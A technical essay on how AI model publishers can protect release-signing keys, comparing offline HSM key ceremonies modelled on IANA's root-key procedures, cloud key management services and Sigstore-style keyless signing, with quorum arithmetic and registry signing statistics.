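Malware on the computer that controls the HSM could record PINs or swap the data to be signed, so CCAT's operators unplug the network cable, disable Wi-Fi and Bluetooth in the firmware, and start the laptop from a USB stick that saves nothing. They then hash the software they are about to install, compare the results with a manifest, and stop if any line doesn't match.

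CCAT keeps the manifest on the same USB stick as the software, so someone who could change the files could also rewrite the manifest to match. IANA publishes the complete operating system for its signing computer along with a SHA-256 hash, so participants can check the copy in the room against the published hash. CCAT could get most of the same benefit by writing the manifest's hash on paper when it prepares the stick and storing the paper separately.

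Other operators take further precautions. In Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2012), the participants agree on a clock before they open the safe and use it for every later entry, so the written log is easier to match to the video. Subzero's *Physical components*, which describes an offline system for cryptocurrency wallets, has operators carry data in and out as QR codes, so they never connect a cable or USB stick that could carry malware. It also recommends running the computer on a battery during the ceremony to isolate it from the mains.

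A new HSM could be a fake, or someone could have opened it in transit, so when it arrives, IANA compares its serial number and the number on its tamper-evident bag with those the manufacturer sent separately. Staff then reseal the HSM and log the new bag number. At the ceremony, they check the bag number against the log, configure the HSM to require the officers' cards, and have it sign a copy of a real request to confirm that it works.

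Mixing up two HSMs can do as much damage as using a fake one. CCAT found that when both of its HSMs were plugged in, some commands went to whichever device the computer had detected first. Its operators therefore plug in only one HSM at a time, and the witness checks that device's serial number against a paper record before the next command.

IANA issues the custodians' cards before generating the root key, so that the HSM never holds a root key that one person could unlock alone. All seven officers attend when a site sets up its first HSM. Each new officer receives two copies of a box key and tries both. When an officer resigns, the old and new officers check the contents of the box together, and IANA replaces the lock in case the old officer kept a copy of the box key.

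### Making the key and certifying the online signer

Three officers insert their cards, and the HSM generates the key pair. The administrator announces the fingerprint, a hash of the public key, to the witnesses and copies the public key onto portable media. Because the fingerprint is on record, the witnesses can expose any later attempt to publish a different public key as the new root.

CCAT, whose root certificate lasts about 27.5 years, has the operator copy the fingerprint by hand onto two sheets of paper while the witness checks each character against the screen. The fingerprint will soon be public, but they work silently so that the operator never gets into the habit of reading values aloud from a page that also lists PINs.

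The root key then certifies the intermediate key, and the danger is that it certifies an attacker's key instead. CCAT's operators generate the intermediate key on the second HSM and create a certificate request containing its public key. They swap HSMs, sign the request with the root key to issue a certificate valid for ten years, and check that the new certificate chains to the root.

IANA can't watch Verisign generate its keys, so it needs other proof that a request is genuine. Before the ceremony, staff hash Verisign's request and confirm the hash by phone or another separate channel. At the ceremony, either a Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out the hash, or the software confirms that the request follows from the previous one. Verisign also signs each set of keys with the key in use, which proves that it has that key's private half. A model publisher that generates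 its online signing key outside the ceremony room could have the release team confirm the request in the same way.

Each request covers a quarter. IANA divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days and signs a set of keys for each slot. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so neighbouring sets overlap. This lets Verisign run the DNS root for three months without anyone using the root key. The officers stay in the room while the HSM is active.

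### Backups, numbered bags and the public record

IANA keeps equipment in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, because the key would be of little use if it existed in only one device. It makes two encrypted backups for each site and restores the key to every other HSM in the building before the ceremony ends. Couriers carry the remaining copies to the other site. If they lose track of a package, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never put it into use. IANA doesn't publish a new root key until every copy has arrived, so nobody relies on the key yet if something goes wrong on the way.

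The participants then seal the HSMs and cards in signed bags with serial numbers and return them to the safes. At the next ceremony, they compare the numbers with the record. An intruder could cut open a bag and put the contents in a new one, but the new bag's number would not match the record.

The record also lets people who weren't there look for mistakes. For the ceremony of 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the planned script, the script with the participants' notes, footage from three cameras, and the computer and HSM logs. An organisation that doesn't want to publish so much can keep a private record. A training script from NSRC, a group that teaches network engineers, has participants seal the video, the script and signed statements in two bundles. One stays near the safe, and the witness puts the other in a bank deposit box, out of reach of anyone at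 the site who might want to alter it.

### Quorums, split backups and threshold signing

"M of N" can refer to three quite different arrangements, and IANA uses two of them.

A quorum of IANA's officers unlocks an HSM that holds the whole root key. The officers' cards contain credentials, not pieces of the key, so three cards are useless without the HSM. But the HSM's software enforces the quorum requirement, so an attacker who could extract the key from the device wouldn't need any cards.

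IANA splits the wrapping key for its backups among seven other volunteers, known as recovery key share holders, and any five of them can rebuild it. They keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or somewhere similar and prove once a year that they still have them. Anyone with five shares and a backup could recover the root key on their own equipment, without any officer's card. CalyxOS's split wrapping key works the same way.

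In threshold signing, the private key never exists whole, even during signing. Each participant uses a share of the key to compute part of a signature, and anyone can combine the parts. An attacker who takes over one machine gets only one share. The combined signature has the same format as an ordinary one, so users can verify it with their existing software.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research's 2025 election showed the danger of setting M equal to N. The election used joint decryption, which works on the same principle, and all three trustees had to take part. One lost his key, and the association had to void the result, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, a three-of-three rule fails about 3% of the time and a two-of-three rule about 0.03%, although a two-of-three rule would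 also let two trustees read the votes without the third.

### Shamir's secret sharing

The usual way to split a key is Shamir's secret sharing, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a straight line that starts at the secret:

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}$$

"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The shares are the values of the line at 1, 2 and 3:

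$$f(1) = 10, \qquad f(2) = 13 \equiv 2, \qquad f(3) = 16 \equiv 5$$

Two points determine a line, so any two people can work back to its starting value, $f(0)$:

- Shares 1 and 2 give a slope of $2 - 10 = -8 \equiv 3$, and the secret is $10 - 3 = 7$.
- Shares 2 and 3 give a slope of $5 - 2 = 3$, and the secret is $2 - 6 = -4 \equiv 7$.
- Shares 1 and 3 give a slope of $(5 - 10)/2$. Since $-5 \equiv 6$, this is $6/2 = 3$, and the secret is again $10 - 3 = 7$.

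One share reveals nothing about the secret. The person holding 10 knows that the secret and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11, but each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope. For a larger quorum, the dealer uses a curve instead of a line. A five-of-seven split uses a polynomial of degree four, which takes at least five points to determine. Real systems replace 11 with a number large enough to hold a cryptographic key.

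The basic scheme does not detect a bad share. If the second person hands over 3 instead of 2, the arithmetic produces the wrong secret, 6. A ceremony should therefore test the shares before anyone takes them home. IANA routinely does this by using the new shares to install the wrapping key on the other HSMs at the site.

Threshold signing avoids putting the key together. With the same numbers, the first two shares give the secret as $2f(1) - f(2)$, or $20 - 2 = 18 \equiv 7$. In a Schnorr signature, which is related to ECDSA, the signer computes $s = k + ed$, where $d$ is the private key, $k$ is a fresh random number and $e$ is a number derived from the message. The first person can send $k_1 + 20e$ and the second $k_2 - 2e$. The sum is $k + 7e$, with $k = k_1 + k_2$, so they have signed with the key 7 although neither of them has seen it. ECDSA is harder to share because its formula multiplies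 two secrets together, so the participants have to exchange more messages. They also have to create their shares jointly, because a computer that generates a key and then splits it has held the whole key.

### The arithmetic of three of seven

Suppose each of seven custodians is available 90% of the time, independently of the others. A three-of-seven quorum fails only if fewer than three can come:

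$$P(\text{quorum met}) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{2} \binom{7}{i}\, 0.9^{\,i}\, 0.1^{\,7-i} \approx 0.9998$$

The organisers would thus get their quorum about 99.98% of the time. If each custodian also has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that an attacker finds three or more is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{7} \binom{7}{i}\, 0.01^{\,i}\, 0.99^{\,7-i} \approx 0.000034$$

or 3.4 in 100,000. Under the same assumptions, a five-of-seven quorum would succeed only 97.4% of the time, but the chance of five corrupt custodians would be about two in a billion. This helps explain why IANA uses the larger number for its backups, which it hopes never to need, and the smaller one for work it has to do every quarter.

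IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) puts the chance of a successful conspiracy below one in a million, assuming 5% of its trusted people are dishonest. At that rate, the chance of three or more corrupt officers is about 0.4%, but conspirators would also need the administrator, the witness and both safe controllers. With two people able to fill each of these four positions, the combined chance falls to about one in three million.

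These figures assume that custodians fail independently, but a single event can affect several of them at once. If there is a 1% chance of an event that keeps everyone at home, the quorum fails just over 1% of the time instead of 0.018%, and recruiting more custodians barely helps because they will be at home too. Corruption can also have a shared cause. If all the custodians work for one company, a manager's order or a compromised laptop system could affect three of them at once. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that would raise the risk of a corrupt quorum about thirtyfold.

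IANA's officers come from different organisations and countries, which solves much of this problem, but they can't completely prevent its staff from acting without them. According to Davies, IANA has drilled open the deposit boxes of two officers who resigned. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to do so again, on film, if officers can't attend and time is short. Without the officers, the probability calculated earlier as one in three million rises to about one in 11,000. Staff who drilled the boxes in secret would leave damage for the officers to find at the next ceremony, so the safeguard is largely detection afterwards.

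### The 2020 and 2021 ceremonies

IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists roughly four ceremonies a year since 2010, with few gaps outside the pandemic. For ten years, IANA could solve every problem on the day it came up.

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff went to replace a lock and couldn't open the safe. The lock registered the correct combination, but the bolt didn't move. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, slowed by the lock's defences against drilling. *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (IANA, 2020) raised the possibility of moving the ceremony to IANA's full replica of the site in Virginia. Davies also worried about losing the quorum, because the officers had flights home. Staff held the ceremony four days late. DNS users saw no effect, because the new signatures weren't needed until April.

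The pandemic then prevented most of the officers from travelling to the next ceremony, due in April. The quorum arithmetic leaves out this kind of shared cause. Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause "high risk of widespread outages", ICANN says*, reported the board's view that parts of the internet could fail in July if nobody could hold the ceremony. IANA had chosen custodians from around the world to prevent collusion, but Davies called that spread "basically your worst enemy" in such a situation.

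IANA considered using the officers' cards without the officers present. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a public mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. IANA did it anyway, but with more safeguards than the proposal suggested. Four of the seven officers sent their credentials separately to four staff members in Los Angeles. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes seven people on site, with the officers following by video and able to interrupt. All seven people on site worked for ICANN or its affiliate, so nobody in the room was independent that day, and the public had to rely on the cameras and the remote officers instead.

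The participants signed three quarters' worth of keys at once, enough to last until the end of March 2021. IANA released the later signatures one quarter at a time. In *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan*, Pavez (2020) announced a repeat for 11 February 2021, again with seven local staff and three quarters of signatures. Quarterly ceremonies didn't resume until October 2021.

Davies later asked in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* whether a system that depends on international travel still made sense. More sites would make it easier to hold ceremonies, but they would also give attackers more places to break into, and each site would go unused for longer. A standby root key would help only if IANA stored it somewhere the same disaster couldn't reach, and guarding a second location equally well is expensive.

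### A smaller ceremony for a model publisher

The quarterly deadline is the easiest part of the procedure for a model publisher to drop. If it certifies an online signer for a year and replaces it a few months early, a jammed safe is only a nuisance. However, a stolen online signer could then be dangerous for longer, particularly to users who never check for revocation.

Without the deadline, the publisher can also manage with fewer custodians. Under the earlier assumptions, a three-of-five quorum would succeed 99.1% of the time, compared with 99.98% for three of seven. That difference matters little if the root can wait a week. Having fewer custodians also lowers the chance that three are corrupt, from 3.4 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

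The publisher probably doesn't need to bring in outsiders from several continents either. IANA needs them because the whole internet depends on a key that no single company should control, whereas a model publisher owns its release key and its management can decide what to sign. Using only employees leaves the publisher without protection against its own management or against anything that affects all its staff at once. Outside custodians, such as a law firm or an auditor, would restore some of that protection if the employees couldn't reach a quorum without them. In a three-of-five quorum, at least three of the five custodians would have to be outsiders.

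A bank vault or a cage in a commercial data centre can replace the purpose-built rooms, although the publisher then relies on someone else's guards and access logs. Subzero suggests using both, in places unlikely to be hit by the same disaster. A live broadcast is optional too. If the publisher keeps the video private, users must trust the publisher or its auditor that the ceremony went as planned. Publishing the script and the root's fingerprint would take little effort and reveal nothing secret.

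CCAT's playbook cuts too much for a key that has to last. It has no step for backing up the root key, so if the only HSM fails during its 27 years, the observatory must create a new root and get every client to trust it. The operators also put the HSM in the same envelope as the sheet with its PIN, so whoever opens the envelope can use the key without the second person who watched the ceremony. A publisher could fix both problems with a second HSM at another site, a tested backup and a quorum of cards stored apart from the devices.

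## The case for renting the hardware from a cloud provider

A publisher that releases a model every few months uses its private key for less than a second a year. If it owns the HSM, it still has to guard the device, the backups and the custodians' cards all year. With a cloud key management service (cloud KMS), the provider does that work, and the publisher creates a key with a few commands. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all sell such services. OpenTitan's engineers already use Google's to sign software for one production stage of their chips.

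### What the provider takes over

The publisher can use certified hardware without buying it. AWS creates and uses its post-quantum signing keys inside HSMs validated at FIPS 140-3 Level 3, and Microsoft lists the same level for the Premium tier of Azure Key Vault. The provider's staff replace failed devices, update their firmware and control who enters the building. Google Cloud markets its service partly on this saving of work, which is large for a company with no HSM specialist.

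Renting also makes backups easier. IANA sends couriers across the United States with encrypted copies of its root key, while an AWS customer can copy a key to another region with a command. AWS's *Document history* dates this feature to June 2021. Each copy has the same identifier and key material as the original and costs $1 a month. The observatory in CCAT's playbook keeps its root key in a single HSM and could have had a second copy for $12 a year.

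A cloud provider can also log every call on its own systems, where an intruder on the release computer can't edit the entries. CalyxOS, by contrast, had to write software to copy entries out of its HSM before the small log filled up. Since April 2026, AWS has also displayed the time and type of each key's last operation, so a publisher can quickly see whether anyone has used the key since the last release (AWS, 2026).

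On Google Cloud, the publisher has to turn on the logging that records signatures. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classes a signature as data access, and according to *Enable Data Access audit logs*, data access logging is off by default for nearly every service. An administrator can also exempt specific accounts from it. Changes to access policies go into a separate log that customers can't turn off. A publisher that wants a record of every signature should enable data access logging for its whole organisation, so that the administrators of one project can't disable it, and set an alert for new exemptions.

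Finally, the same access-control system governs who may read a storage bucket and who may sign with a key. Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture* claims that this system is less prone to misconfiguration than a custom HSM setup. This is a vendor's judgement, but it is plausible for a team that edits cloud policies every week and would operate its own HSM only twice a year.

### A signing call, step by step

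Suppose a release job, the automated program that publishes a model, has written the manifest and needs a signature from a key in AWS KMS.

The job first needs a credential. AWS can issue a temporary one through its Security Token Service, as described in aws-elixir's *AWS.KMS*, which reproduces Amazon's documentation. The job proves its identity to the service, typically with a token from the system that runs the build, and receives a credential that soon expires. This is safer than storing a permanent access key, which a thief could use until somebody noticed.

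Next, the job hashes the manifest. AWS KMS accepts messages of up to 4 KB and hashes them itself, but the caller has to hash anything larger. A manifest for forty files is close to that limit, so the job should always do its own hashing. *Future-proofing data integrity* (Etemad, 2026) explains that such limits exist because HSMs and key management services have too little bandwidth and processing power to take in very large messages. The job must also label the 32-byte result as a digest. If it labels the result as an ordinary message, KMS will hash it again and return a signature that fails when users check it against the manifest.

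The job then sends AWS KMS the digest, the key's identifier and the name of the algorithm. It signs this request with the temporary credential, so KMS can identify the sender and detect any change made in transit. KMS checks the access policy, which defines who may do what with the key. The policy can include conditions, such as requiring the request to come from a particular account. On Google Cloud, the equivalent check is for a permission called "useToSign".

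If the policy allows the request, KMS passes the digest to an HSM. Customers can't contact the HSM directly because AWS reserves it for KMS (AWS, 2024). The HSM computes the signature, and KMS returns it and logs the call. Users can verify the model without a cloud account because the publisher can download the public key once and distribute it by any means.

The OMS signing tool connects to an HSM through PKCS#11. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS release notes* record a PKCS#11 library in September 2021, so the tool should work with a key there much as it does with one in a local device. The publisher has to write a small adapter for a service without such a library.

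### Shared, single-tenant and customer-run services

In the cheapest services, many customers share HSMs. In a single-tenant service, the provider sets aside part of several HSMs for one customer but still runs them. In a customer-run cluster, the customer's staff create the users and administer the keys, and the provider supplies working hardware.

The table gives approximate prices for one elliptic-curve key in shared services and for the smallest usual installation in the others. The AWS and Google figures come from the companies' own price lists, including Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing*. The Azure figures come less directly, from a blog post by Infisical, which sells software for managing secrets, and from CostBench's price-tracking page, *All Azure Key Vault Plans & Pricing*.

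| Service | Who controls the key | What a quorum can cover | Can the private key leave? | Signing in hardware | Price per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS (shared) | Customer sets the policy, AWS runs the HSMs | No built-in quorum for signing | No | RSA, ECDSA, Ed25519, ML-DSA | $1 |
| Google Cloud HSM (shared) | Customer sets the policy, Google runs the HSMs | No built-in quorum for signing | No | RSA, ECDSA | $2.50 |
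| Azure Key Vault Premium (shared) | Customer sets the policy, Microsoft runs the HSMs | No built-in quorum for signing | Only to an attested environment | RSA, ECDSA | $5 |
| Google Single-tenant Cloud HSM | Customer's administrators manage the instance, Google runs the HSMs | Managing the instance | No | RSA, ECDSA | $3,500 |
| Azure Managed HSM | Customer holds the recovery secrets, Microsoft runs the HSMs | Recovering the HSM | Only to an attested environment | RSA, ECDSA | $2,340 |
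| AWS CloudHSM (customer-run) | Customer's own HSM users | Administration, key export and signing | Yes, wrapped | RSA, ECDSA | $2,380 for two HSMs |

Signatures add almost nothing to these prices. AWS charges $0.15 per 10,000 signatures, so a publisher that releases monthly would pay just over $12 a year in total. Two CloudHSM devices would cost about $28,000 a year, and Google's single-tenant service would cost $42,000.

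For that money, AWS CloudHSM can require a quorum for signing, the only feature in the table that directly limits what someone can do with a stolen release credential. The key's owner sets the number of approvals when generating or importing the key, and it can't exceed the number of users who share the key. The owner can also require a quorum for key wrapping, so that one person can't export a copy.

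Google's quorum follows a different procedure, described in Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview*. An administrator proposes a change, such as disabling the instance, and enough colleagues then sign a challenge with control keys that they made outside Google. The proposal expires after 24 hours if nobody has carried out the change. Developers can create keys and sign with them without the quorum's approval, so a thief with the release job's credential could sign as easily as in the shared service. The quorum also has to refresh the instance at least every 730 days, or Google disables it. If the customer loses too many control keys to form a quorum, Google can't restore access, and the release key eventually becomes unusable.

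Azure Managed HSM carries a similar risk. Each customer gets three HSM partitions that work as one, and keeps the "security domain", the encrypted secrets needed to rebuild the HSM elsewhere. A customer that loses the security domain can lose every key for good. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* acknowledges that it is hard to protect data from people with physical access or high privileges, but maintains that Microsoft's staff can't override the customer's decisions about keys. Microsoft also sells a customer-run cluster, described in its *FAQ about Azure Cloud HSM*, which supports PKCS#11 and code signing and costs a fixed amount per cluster-hour.

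All three companies let customers import keys. AWS extended this to every type of key in June 2023, except keys in custom key stores. A publisher could therefore generate a release key in its own HSM, keep a wrapped backup and import the key into two clouds. It would have to protect the backup as carefully as any key it owned outright. A key created inside AWS KMS or Google's services cannot be exported. Azure can release a key that the customer marked as exportable at creation, but only to a computer that first proves it is running approved software in a protected environment.

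Google offers two further options for publishers that want to own the hardware. It can pass signing requests to a key in an outside key manager, for about $3 a month plus the cost of the key manager, and it hosts some customers' own HSMs in its facilities.

The choice of algorithm matters less for now. Every service in the table offers ECDSA on the P-256 and P-384 curves, which the OMS tool accepts. AWS's *Key spec reference* also lists ML-DSA, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Google made ML-DSA generally available in July 2026 but offers it only for keys held in software, so its customers must choose between a post-quantum key and a key in an HSM.

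### The attacker with a valid credential

Critics of cloud HSMs argue that the certified hardware protects against the wrong attack. Engineers designed HSMs to stop people from stealing keys, and the early devices each served one company, in its own building, connected to a single computer or a private network. A cloud KMS takes requests over the internet, and another company's staff run it. An attacker who finds a credential left in a configuration file or build script can send the same request as the release job. The request passes the policy check and the HSM signs it, so the attacker doesn't need to open the device in its guarded data centre.

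The critics also object that HSMs have become less strict to suit the cloud. Operators once had to insert smart cards to restart an HSM after a power failure, but newer ones can unlock automatically. *HSM and TPM Failures in Cloud* (2025) also lists complex permissions and attacks through programming interfaces among the weaknesses that a move to the cloud introduces. That conflicts with Google's claim about misconfiguration, though both could be right. A cloud policy for one key is easy to write, but a large company may have thousands of policies, and an error in one can give someone access to the key.

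Much of this objection applies to any HSM that a release system can reach. The intruder who got packages signed at Red Hat in 2008 used an HSM that Red Hat owned. Renting does add ways to obtain a valid credential. An administrator of the cloud account may be able to grant themselves permission to sign from anywhere, and the publisher also has to trust the provider's staff and software. These risks are a strong argument against keeping a root key that users will pin for ten years in a cloud KMS, but a much weaker one against keeping an online signer's key there, because the signer has to be on a network anyway.

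### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

A publisher can put the key in a cloud account that contains nothing else. AWS lets one account use a key that belongs to another, so the release job can run in the engineers' usual account while only two or three people administer the key's account. An intruder who gains administrator access to the build system then can't change the key's policy. However, an intruder who steals the credential of a program that is allowed to sign can still use the key.

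Requiring approval before signing deals with that theft, but in a shared KMS the publisher has to build that step. AWS has a general feature called Multi-party approval, but it covers only a predefined list of operations (AWS, *Welcome*, 2025). In April 2026, AWS added the import of root certificates into its payment service to that list (AWS, 2026). An import can now require approval from two or more people, even if the person requesting it already has permission. A release key needs the same rule for signatures, but the KMS document history lists no such feature.

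The publisher can instead run a small service in the key's account that counts approvals, as it would in front of an HSM it owned, and allow only that service to sign. The release job then never holds a credential for the key, so an attacker who steals the job's credential can only request signatures. Anyone who takes over the approval service can still sign whatever they like, so the service should be as simple as possible. CloudHSM's quorum removes that weak point because the HSM itself enforces the quorum, but the approvers still have to check what they are approving.

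Rate limits help less with a release key than with most other keys, because an attacker with a backdoored model needs only one signature. In 2019 Google raised its default limit from 600 cryptographic requests a minute to 60,000, with a lower limit for HSM keys. Customers can set a smaller number, but even one request a minute would allow 1,440 signatures a day.

Alerts work far better for release keys than for a bank's payment key, because legitimate release signatures are rare. A payment key may sign thousands of times an hour, which makes one false signature hard to spot. A model publisher can set Google's log to alert its security team to every signing call, and check each call against its own record of approved manifests. The alert arrives after the signature is made, so it shortens an attack but doesn't prevent it.

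### An offline root with a signer in the cloud

A publisher can combine the two positions by keeping an offline root key in HSMs it owns and an online signing key in a cloud KMS. The release team creates the signing key in the KMS and uses it to sign a certificate request containing the matching public key. At a key ceremony, the root then certifies the signing key for a year.

This design limits the harm from a stolen cloud credential, a deleted key, a locked account or a breach at the provider. In each case the publisher certifies a new signer, with another provider if necessary, and users keep the root they already have. Because the publisher can replace the signer, it doesn't matter that the signer can't leave the cloud. The design doesn't help if someone steals the root. It also requires the ceremony, custodians and two secure sites that renting was supposed to avoid, although the publisher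 needs them only about once a year.

For example, a publisher's root might certify two signers in January, a P-256 key in AWS KMS and a spare at Google that costs $2.50 a month. In March the publisher releases a 131 GB model. The release job writes the manifest, and two approvers check and sign the manifest's digest, as they would for a key in the publisher's own HSM.

The job sends the manifest and both approvals to the approval service, which computes the digest itself and checks that both approvals match it. The service obtains a credential valid for 15 minutes and sends the 32-byte digest to KMS, which signs it for $0.000015. The service puts the signature and the signer's certificate in the model's signature file, and stores the manifest with the identifier of the KMS log entry. A user's program checks the signature, follows the certificate to the root and accepts the model.

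In June an intruder takes over the approval service and signs a backdoored copy of the model. No release is due, so the alert stands out, and the security team disables the AWS key within the hour. The publisher sets up a clean approval service for the spare key at Google and re-signs the manifests of its genuine models with that key, which takes twenty calls for the twenty models in circulation. Only the root can revoke the AWS key's certificate, so the publisher then holds a ceremony to do that. Users' programs will accept the backdoored copy until they receive the revocation.

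If the intruder also obtained a trusted timestamp in June, programs that never receive the revocation notice may keep accepting that copy even after the signer's certificate expires in January.

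## The case for keeping no lasting key

A publisher that owns or rents an HSM still has a private key that somebody could misuse years later. Advocates of short-lived certificate signing, often called keyless signing, prefer to keep no lasting key. Their signing program makes a new key for each release, uses it once and deletes it. A thief who breaks in later finds no key to steal, and the publisher needs no safe, custodians or encrypted backups. Every signature also goes into a public log, where anyone, including the publisher, can see each use of the publisher's name.

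### How Sigstore signs a release

When an employee signs a model with the OMS tool's default settings, which use Sigstore, the tool shows a link for logging in with an identity provider. This is an outside service, such as Google or GitHub, that confirms who is signing. The provider returns a token, a signed statement that the employee controls an address such as releases@example.com. An automated release job has no browser, but Sigstore's *Security model* explains that a build system such as GitHub Actions can present a token identifying the job.

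The tool generates a key pair in the computer's memory and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate for the public key. The certificate contains the email address and the name of the provider that vouched for it, and it expires after about ten minutes.

The tool then signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, the public log. Rekor adds an entry and returns a proof that the log contains it. The tool puts the signature, certificate and proof into the model's signature file and discards the private key.

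To verify the model, a user states which email address and which provider to expect. The user's program checks that Fulcio issued the certificate to that address, that the signature fits the manifest, and that the log has an entry for it. It also checks that the signature dates from the minutes when the certificate was valid. (The time came from Rekor at first, and newer versions of Sigstore get it from a separate timestamping service.)

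Every signature comes with a trusted timestamp, so people can download a model and verify its signature years after the ten-minute certificate expires. Checking the timestamp also makes a stolen temporary key nearly useless. If a thief copies the key from the computer's memory and signs with it an hour later, the timestamp falls outside the certificate's valid period and users' programs reject the signature.

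Rekor can't send every user the whole log. Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, report that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its release in 2021. The log therefore arranges its entries in a hash tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash represents everything. To prove that an entry is in the tree, it supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the user's program recomputes the top. The number of hashes grows slowly with the size of the log:

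$$\lceil \log_2 46{,}000{,}000 \rceil = 26$$

Twenty-six 32-byte hashes take up 832 bytes, which fits easily in a signature file. If Rekor later removed or altered an entry, the top hash would change, and anyone who had saved the old one could show that something was wrong.

That protection depends on people watching the log, and the 17 practitioners Kalu and colleagues interviewed hardly mentioned doing this. A model publisher has so few releases that it could investigate every new entry under its name, as it would every signing call in a cloud KMS. But outsiders can watch Sigstore's log too, unlike the KMS's, so the publisher can't quietly sign a second version of a model for one customer and have it pass the normal check.

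The temporary key stays in an ordinary computer's memory for a few minutes. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) proposes generating all such keys in a central service, which an HSM could protect. This keeps the keys away from malware on the build machine, but everyone who signs has to trust the service not to sign anything else in their name.

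### A name instead of a key

With Sigstore, users pin the signer's name instead of a public key, and these names often change between releases. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found that if users of software packages had pinned the full identity in each certificate, 75.8% of packages with at least two keyless releases would have set off an alert, mostly without any attack. When an automated job signs a release, its certificate usually names the code repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag it ran from. A release built from the tag "v2.1" therefore has a different signer identity from one built from "v2.0".

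Users can avoid most of these alerts by pinning only the repository and the workflow. IBM avoids them by signing its Granite models under a single email address, but it then has to keep that address for as long as people use the models and protect the account behind it. The main risk of keeping no lasting key is that anyone who takes over the account, the identity provider or the build system can sign as the publisher.

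### What practitioners say

Advocates can point to companies' own complaints about keys. Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*. Ten people from nine organisations raised key management, making it the most common difficulty. They complained about generating keys, storing them and distributing public keys to users, and some suggested keyless signing as the remedy. One said that with Sigstore, "you don't have to worry about long-lasting static SSH keys".

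The 2025 study of Sigstore uses the same interviews, except one with a person who knew too little about the tools, so it isn't independent confirmation. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees worked at organisations that used Sigstore. Eight people praised Sigstore's ease of use, four praised how it handles signers' identities, and three praised its short-lived keys.

The interviewees were unusually likely to favour Sigstore. The researchers began with the organising committee of KubeCon, a conference for the cloud software community that Sigstore came from, and found the rest through recommendations and their own contacts. Some interviewees had helped build Sigstore, as had one of the researchers, who stayed out of the study design and the initial analysis. A follow-up survey, meant to test the findings more widely, received only seven usable responses in five months.

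Six of the 13 organisations had more than 1,500 employees, so the sample did include people who could afford HSMs. But neither study was designed to compare Sigstore with a well-run HSM. Of the 13 Sigstore users, six came from organisations that had previously used no signing tool, and three from organisations that had used PGP, an older system in which people usually manage their own keys. Sigstore can be much better than both and still be no better than Red Hat's arrangement.

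Of the four who didn't use Sigstore, two worked at companies with in-house signing tools and worried about the risk of depending on outside code. A third, who used PGP, had doubts about Sigstore's privacy and its maintainers. The fourth worked for the organisation that owned the tool it used. Large organisations in the sample were more likely to keep their own systems or to delay full adoption.

Several complaints about Sigstore matter less for models. Four people had trouble with the free service's limits on signatures, but one of them signed hundreds of container images a day. Three wanted to verify signatures on machines with no connection to the log. The OMS signature file now includes the log's proof, so a machine that already has Sigstore's public keys can check the proof offline.

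Privacy could be a bigger problem. Five people thought the public log unsuitable for private software. Privacy could also matter for models that will be released publicly, because the Coalition for Secure AI advises publishers to sign as soon as training ends. Competitors could then see in the public log when a company had finished something, possibly months before the launch.

Later evidence suggests that Sigstore and similar tools replace some of the work of managing keys with other work. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, analysed about 3,900 problem reports and discussions from the developers' sites of five such systems, covering November 2021 to November 2025. Users often had trouble with command-line tools, with writing policies about whom to trust, and with verification. The number of reports fell over time for several projects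 and rose for one, but the declines could reflect either better software or fewer users. A publisher that gives up its release key still has to tell users exactly which identity to accept, and users have to configure that correctly.

### What went wrong with lasting keys in public registries

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people signed before keyless signing was common. The researchers collected packages with at least five versions from 2015 to 2023 and checked whether the signatures were valid. The table shows their results for 2023.

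| Registry | Items signed | Signatures that were valid | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | 97.1% | 72.9% | PGP, compulsory |
| PyPI (Python) | 0.2% | 48.4% | PGP, withdrawn in May 2023 |
| Docker Hub (containers) | 1.0% | 100% | Docker Content Trust |
| Hugging Face (models) | 0.1% | 23.9% | PGP signatures on individual changes |

On Maven Central and PyPI, more than 99% of the failures involved the public key. It had expired, the owner had revoked it, or the researchers couldn't find it on any of four key servers. Some of the expired keys had probably been valid when the publisher signed, but PGP offered no definitive way to tell, a problem Sigstore's timestamps solve. On Maven Central, though, 16.8% of the items whose key eventually expired had signatures made after the expiry date.

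On Hugging Face, the only model hub in the study, people made about two million changes to models in 2023 and signed about 1,240 of them. The site marked only 296 of those signatures as verified. The researchers couldn't find out why the rest failed because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys. Each signature also covered one change to a model rather than the whole release.

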